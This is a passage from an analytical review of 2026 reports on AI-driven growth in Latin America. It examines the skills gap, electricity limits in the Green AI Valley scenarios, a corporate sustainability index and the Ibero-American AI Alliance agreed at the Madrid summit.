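*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) also supports the claim that the region lacks AI specialists. It reports that the region's AI talent gap with the world average has widened faster since 2022. The region produces 6.6% of world GDP but receives only 1.12% of world investment in AI. Chile's national AI centre and the UN's economic commission produce the index independently of ARGIA and Adecco, although the EU funded it through Global Gateway.

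Soto and colleagues also describe an accelerating loss of talent. This is a problem for the skills report's scenarios, in which newly trained experts stay and work in the region. If a government trains programmers without attracting employers for them, its spending may contribute to another country's growth instead.

Evidence on soft skills comes mostly from surveys. In Ecuador, human resources specialists ranked teamwork and communication as the most sought-after skills, according to *Trabajo en equipo y comunicación son las habilidades más buscadas*, an article in the business magazine Ekos. Only 36% chose the use of AI, and 31% chose specialised technical skills. This matches the pattern in Adecco's data, but recruiters' preferences do not show how many workers lack these skills.

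Workers are also learning without new public programmes. In a survey in Inversor Latam's *El avance de la IA acelera el cambio de habilidades* (2026), 88% said they had already applied new skills at work, and 64% had needed to learn new tools. If such learning is common, part of the gap may close in the baseline too, so the gain from additional training would be smaller. These answers don't measure how well people learned or whether they became more productive.

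The baseline looks optimistic. Productivity contributes 0.86 points a year to it, compared with 0.18 between 2005 and 2019, and Muñoz and colleagues question whether such an improvement would last. They attribute 0.59 points to technology and skilled workers, leaving an unexplained 0.26 that they consider normal for the region. But the historical figures they show for comparison still include technology and skills, so they aren't equivalent to the 0.26.

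The region's recent record gives more reason for doubt. According to the foreword to the index by Soto and colleagues, the region grew by 1% a year from 2015 to 2024, the lowest rate in seven decades. Output per worker fell by 0.3% a year over the same period, according to Ekos' *América Latina en la era inteligente*, an article linked to a McKinsey business forum. These years include the pandemic. A low baseline would make 3.31% growth much less likely, though it would not by itself reduce the 0.81 points that training adds.

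The skills report seems to have attracted little press coverage. There appears to be no public independent review of its estimates, and no public reply from its authors to criticism.

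## 2026: electricity as a limit on growth from AI

The alliance and skills reports assume that new digital equipment will always have enough electricity. Melguizo and Muñoz turned to electricity in their book *El código verde: IA + Energía* (2026). MWC Barcelona lists it in English as *The Green Code*, with a subtitle about how energy efficiency will decide the digital race.

In the book, Melguizo and Muñoz make three points against common beliefs, and Balmaseda and colleagues repeated these points in their Santander slides. The first is that the cloud is a physical network of data centres, and training and running AI models could take up to 4% of the world's electricity by 2030. The second is that everyday use, rather than training, can account for more than 60% of the electricity a model consumes. The third is that demand is growing faster than efficiency, although each generation of chips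 does more work per watt. Melguizo and Muñoz call this a digital Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. The comparison holds only if efficiency itself causes the extra use by making AI cheaper. If demand is growing for other reasons, AI still uses less electricity with the better chips than it would without them.

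The sustainability report estimates the problem's effect on growth. Balmaseda and colleagues presented its main results on 26 August 2026 and referred their audience to Fundación Carolina's website for the studies. Their slides include the model's equations and results but not its parameter values.

### How a power shortage enters the model

The sustainability report keeps the production function of the two earlier books and adds a variable, S, for the sufficiency of electricity. S depends on the electricity available and on the amount that technological capital needs in normal conditions. When supply covers the need, all the equipment works at full capacity. When it doesn't, part of the equipment is wasted:

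effective technological capital = S^θ × technological capital

The exponent θ measures how strongly an electricity shortage reduces the work data centres do. Suppose that data centres need 100 units of electricity and get 80, and that S is the ratio of supply to need, 0.8. If θ is 1, the data centres do the work of 80% of their equipment. If θ is 0.5, they do 89%, perhaps because operators can postpone the least urgent tasks, and if θ is 2, they do 64%. Balmaseda and colleagues describe equipment beyond the limit as installed but unproductive, which corresponds to a θ of 1. S also appears in the equation for productivity, so a shortage reduces output in two ways.

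A real shortage might work differently. Companies usually secure a grid connection before they buy servers, so if power were short, they would more often build a data centre in another country than leave one idle. The region would then miss the growth, but nobody would have wasted money on the equipment. If data centres get power ahead of other customers, households and factories could face higher prices or power cuts.

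### Two scenarios for 2035

Balmaseda and colleagues compare two paths with a baseline in which technological capital follows its past trend and power generation keeps up with the economy. Their technology deployment scenario follows a projection by OLADE, the Latin American Energy Organization. In the Green AI Valley, the region becomes a world centre for computing. Dividing annual demand by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load in gigawatts (GW):

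| Scenario | Extra demand in 2035 | Average load | Power supply | GDP in 2035 compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology deployment | 120 TWh | 14 GW | Uses up the surplus by 2035 | +7.6% |
| Green AI Valley, enough power | 300 TWh | 34 GW | Grows with demand | +15.4% |
| Green AI Valley, power shortage | 300 TWh | 34 GW | Falls short from 2031 | +7.6% |

The 7.6% for technology deployment is inferred from Balmaseda and colleagues, who give that figure for the Green AI Valley with a shortage and add that a much less ambitious deployment would achieve the same.

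The gains are large compared with those in the earlier books. If the baseline grows by 2.5% a year, GDP has to grow about 1.5 points faster every year to be 15.4% above the baseline after ten years. The alliance report's best case added 0.84 points for four years, and the skills report's combination of training and technology reached 3.57% growth for five years. Balmaseda and colleagues show that combination again in their slides.

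They call the difference between 15.4% and 7.6% the cost of not acting. But the two 7.6% figures match because the model assumes that equipment beyond the surplus produces nothing, so a region that builds too much ends up with the same output as one that builds only what the surplus can power. The 7.8-point difference therefore measures the extra output from the larger plan when it has electricity. It doesn't measure what the region would lose by staying cautious, because a cautious region could follow OLADE's path and gain 7.6% without paying for idle data centres.

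The size of the Green AI Valley is also uncertain. Its 300 TWh are a quarter of world demand for advanced computing, which implies a world total of 1,200 TWh. But Balmaseda and colleagues also cite a projection by Schneider Electric's research institute in which AI uses about 1,370 TWh in 2035, 14 times as much as now. A quarter of that would be 343 TWh. The gap may arise because "advanced computing" covers less than AI as a whole. They also cite OpenAI's target of 250 GW of computing capacity by 2033. Running all year, that capacity would use 2,190 TWh, 60% more than the institute's projection for AI worldwide in 2035.

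Balmaseda and colleagues argue that all projections, however precise, show demand rising. That justifies planning for more demand, but the estimated loss from a shortage depends on how much demand rises. If world demand reached only 600 TWh, a quarter of it would be 150 TWh, not far above the 120 TWh that the region can supply in the model, and most of the 7.8-point loss would disappear.

The share is harder to defend than the world total. Soto and colleagues report that Latin America receives 1.12% of world AI investment, so the region would have to attract far more computing within nine years. OLADE's projection, the only one of these regional estimates from outside ARGIA, is two fifths of the Green AI Valley's demand.

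### Installed capacity and continuous supply

Balmaseda and colleagues illustrate the region's electricity surplus with figures for 2024, when power stations had a combined capacity of about 545 GW and demand peaked at close to 233 GW. The Green AI Valley's average load of 34 GW would take up only 11% of the 312 GW gap. If peak demand grows at 1.96% a year, the rate they report for electricity demand since 2015, it will be about 289 GW in 2035, or 323 GW with the Green AI Valley, which is still well below the 2024 capacity.

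On these numbers the region would not come close to running out of electricity, yet in the model an extra load averaging 14 GW uses up the surplus by 2035. The surplus in the model must therefore be far smaller than the gap between capacity and peak demand, and the slides don't show how Balmaseda and colleagues derive one from the other. This is a serious omission, because the size of the surplus determines when the Green AI Valley runs short and how much growth it loses.

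There are good reasons to use a smaller figure than ARGIA's total. Capacity is the most that a plant can produce at one moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night, wind varies, and dams depend on rain, but a data centre needs power at almost every hour. *Preparación para la transición energética* (2025), a study by the World Economic Forum with OLADE and the consultancy Accenture, puts the region's renewable capacity at 366.5 GW, about two thirds of ARGIA's total. Hydropower provides 52.5% of the region's electricity. In a drought its output falls while its capacity stays the same, so part of the apparent surplus is a reserve for dry years.

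Brazil has 58% of the region's renewable capacity, but spare power there can't supply a data centre in Mexico. Grids lose an average of 13.5% of the electricity they carry, so delivering 300 TWh would require generating about 347 TWh, although losses would probably be lower for large customers connected to high-voltage lines.

The surplus may not be very clean either. Operators normally run wind and solar plants whenever they can, because the fuel is free. The idle plants are more often those that burn gas, oil or coal, and running them around the clock for AI would raise emissions. A Green AI Valley would need new renewable plants and storage even if existing capacity were sufficient.

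Building them is feasible in principle. The Green AI Valley needs 180 TWh more than the technology deployment scenario, an average of about 21 GW. If solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, supplying that takes 82 GW of panels. The region's renewable capacity grew by 7.1% in 2024, or about 24 GW, so adding that much would take between three and four years at the same pace. But ordinary growth in demand also requires new plants, and panels alone would not power data centres at night.

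Money is a tighter constraint. The World Economic Forum expected the region to invest $70 billion in clean energy in 2025, but estimates that it needs $150 billion a year by 2030. Grids alone need about $30 billion a year until 2035. High interest rates and limited access to capital hold investment back, and in 2024 the region attracted only 5% of the world's private investment in clean energy. This shortfall supports ARGIA's central argument that digital plans need an energy plan, but it also makes the 15.4% less likely.

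### Where the benefits of computing go

A bigger weakness of the 15.4% estimate than electricity may be the ARGIA model's assumption that technological capital raises productivity in the economy where it is located. That is reasonable for software in a Peruvian factory, but if Latin America hosted a quarter of the world's advanced computing, much of it would serve users elsewhere. A Chilean data centre serving German companies would raise productivity mainly in Germany. Chile would gain construction work, electricity sales, taxes and some permanent jobs.

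Foreign ownership would reduce the benefit further. GDP includes the profits of a foreign company's data centre even if the owner sends them abroad, so a 15.4% increase in GDP could mean a much smaller increase in the income of the region's people.

Andrés Gluski, chief executive of AES, one of the largest suppliers of power to US data centres, favours a different strategy. In *Andrés Gluski, CEO de AES*, an interview by Fidanza, he argues that Latin America should not try to copy the US model of AI. He would rather see AI reach the poorest people through their phones, as mobile telephony reached them earlier. This strategy would need less electricity in the region, because people can use AI that runs elsewhere, but it would leave Latin America dependent on foreign computing, which Melguizo and his co-authors want to avoid.

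### The corporate sustainability index

Balmaseda and colleagues built the Ibero-American Corporate Sustainability Index to identify the companies that would carry out the energy transition, which the growth model can't do. Clarity AI's database has 1,381 companies, and they scored the 958 that had complete data for 2024. The average is 52.5 out of 100, and the middle half of the companies score between 33 and 72. Companies with gaps in their data may manage their resources less carefully, so leaving out almost a third of the sample could raise the average.

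The score has four pillars. Three measure a company's footprint: its emissions and energy use per unit of value it produces, its use of renewable power, and its consumption and recycling of water. The fourth, environmental management, covers policies, targets and disclosure. Because the score combines all four, a company cannot rank high on its policies and targets alone.

Finance and technology lead the ranking. Agile Content, a Spanish technology company, comes first with 99.1, and six of the top ten are banks or insurers. Materials, energy and utilities come last. Balmaseda and colleagues attribute this partly to the nature of the work, since a mine needs more energy and water than an insurer.

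They nevertheless use the scores to argue that digitalisation and sustainability reinforce each other. "Digital pioneers" typically score 75.5 and "digital adopters" 32.5. But Balmaseda and colleagues assign digital maturity by sector. The pioneers are finance and consumer discretionary, which covers non-essential goods and services, and the adopters are energy, materials and basic consumer goods, so the comparison is largely between banks and mines. A bank with outdated software would still count as a pioneer and use little water. The published definitions also don't assign technology or communications companies to any group, although these would be the obvious pioneers.

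Comparisons within sectors suggest how much the type of business matters. Protecta, a Peruvian insurer, scores 97.2 overall but only 65.0 against other financial companies, even though it ranks first among them. The Chilean company Pampa Calichera scores 86.1 overall but 100 within materials. Balmaseda and colleagues don't report a fair test of the claim, which would compare more and less digital companies in the same sector, such as two mines of similar size.

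Emissions along the value chain, from suppliers to customers, weaken the claim further. The main index leaves them out to make companies easier to compare. When Balmaseda and colleagues include them, finance and energy fall in the ranking, and digital pioneers appear at both extremes. A good result on a company's own emissions hardly predicts its result for the value chain. They conclude, more modestly, that digital and environmental leadership are compatible, and the high scores of some technology companies support that.

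Power companies that use only renewable sources score 63.1, against 35.4 for non-renewable ones. Renewable companies were bound to have an advantage, because the score includes the use and generation of renewable power.

Balmaseda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The sample consists of leading listed companies, so the results do not extend to small and medium-sized ones. The index measures resource use per unit of value, and a large, efficient company may still emit more in total than a small, wasteful one. Companies that disclose little lose points even if they perform well.

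The score also rises with company size, from 43.8 among the smallest companies in the sample to 59.7 among the largest. Balmaseda and colleagues attribute this to more formal policies at large companies. They conclude that small and medium-sized businesses operate just as efficiently, which contradicts their own warning about the sample.

### The three recommendations

Balmaseda and colleagues first recommend an industrial policy that would plan digital infrastructure, energy, finance and training together. Its tools include single offices for permits, public purchasing that favours clean cloud services, and conditional tax incentives. They point to Chile's national data centre plan, which speeds up connections and standardises environmental criteria, and to Brazil's Redata scheme, which ties incentives to renewable electricity, efficient water use and local research. Digital development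 bonds would help pay for the projects.

Joint planning makes sense because governments that promote data centres without consulting grid operators can cause the kind of electricity shortage shown in the model. But the model leaves out the risk of building too much. If governments build power stations to supply 300 TWh and data centres need only 120, households and other businesses may have to pay for the unused capacity. Governments could reduce this risk by approving plants in stages or by making data centre companies pay for the capacity they reserve.

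Spain shows how quickly such conditions cause disputes. In August 2026 its government planned to require data centres to back 80% of their consumption with renewable power, according to *El Gobierno exigirá que el 80% del consumo energético de los centros* (Europa Press, 2026). The plan called for new renewable plants and applied hour by hour, so a company could not offset night-time use with surplus solar power from noon. The hourly requirement directly addresses the difference between capacity and continuous supply. *Madrid recurre el decreto estatal sobre centros de datos* (Herrera Nieto, 2026) reports that by November the Madrid region had decided to challenge the decree in court. The region's Miguel López-Valverde warned that investment and jobs could move to France or Portugal. Latin American governments competing for the same data centres would face the same pressure to relax their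 rules.

The second recommendation, common standards for disclosing the energy and water use of digital infrastructure, is the easiest to support. The standards would be useful whether demand reaches 120 or 300 TWh, and planners could compare the projections with measured use. People who live near a proposed data centre could also see how much local water it would use. Governments would still need rules to decide who gets the water in a dry year.

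The third is simpler environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting by companies, with fewer indicators, help for small firms and independent certification. Balmaseda and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 studies in which about 90% found no negative link between sustainability and financial results, and a later review in which about 58% of the studies of companies found a positive link. They conclude that nobody can claim a systematic effect on profits in either direction, because the studies measure sustainability in so many ways.

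Their new version of ESG would have digitalisation, energy and transparency as its three pillars. Fewer indicators would save companies work, but neither water nor the treatment of workers and communities is a pillar. A data centre's neighbours may want information on these, so a government that adopted the simpler system would do well to keep water in it.

### Reception and the Madrid summit

The sustainability report seems to have received little press attention so far. Balmaseda and colleagues presented it at a summer course that its publisher, Fundación Carolina, helped to organise, so the presentation was not an independent test of the report. They hoped that the Ibero-American summit in Madrid on 4 and 5 November 2026 would take up green AI, and listed three themes for it: digital sovereignty, computing capacity, and sustainability and the energy mix.

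The day before the summit, ministers agreed to create an Ibero-American AI Alliance. Triana (2026), in *Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial*, reports that the agreement was to go to the leaders for adoption. Ruiz Devesa (2026), in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, describes a final declaration by consensus and new cooperation agreements, but warns that governments have yet to carry out many of the measures. Press accounts don't make clear whether the leaders formally adopted the AI Alliance.

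The ministers' text covers data, language models and computing, according to Europa Press's *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). Each country would decide which data to share and on what terms. Governments would cooperate on AI systems for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, building on projects such as Chile's LATAM GPT and Brazil's SoberanIA. They would also organise existing computing resources and match them with users, without having to build new regional infrastructure. Membership is voluntary, and countries can contribute money or help in kind.

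The AI Alliance is far from a Green AI Valley. It pursues digital sovereignty mainly through data and languages, and pooling existing computers requires little new electricity. In an accompanying declaration, ministers promised to adopt AI in a "sustainable and responsible" way, but the reported terms include no target for power generation or duty to disclose energy or water use. Brazil and Mexico, which have the most renewable capacity in the region, did not send their top leaders to the summit.
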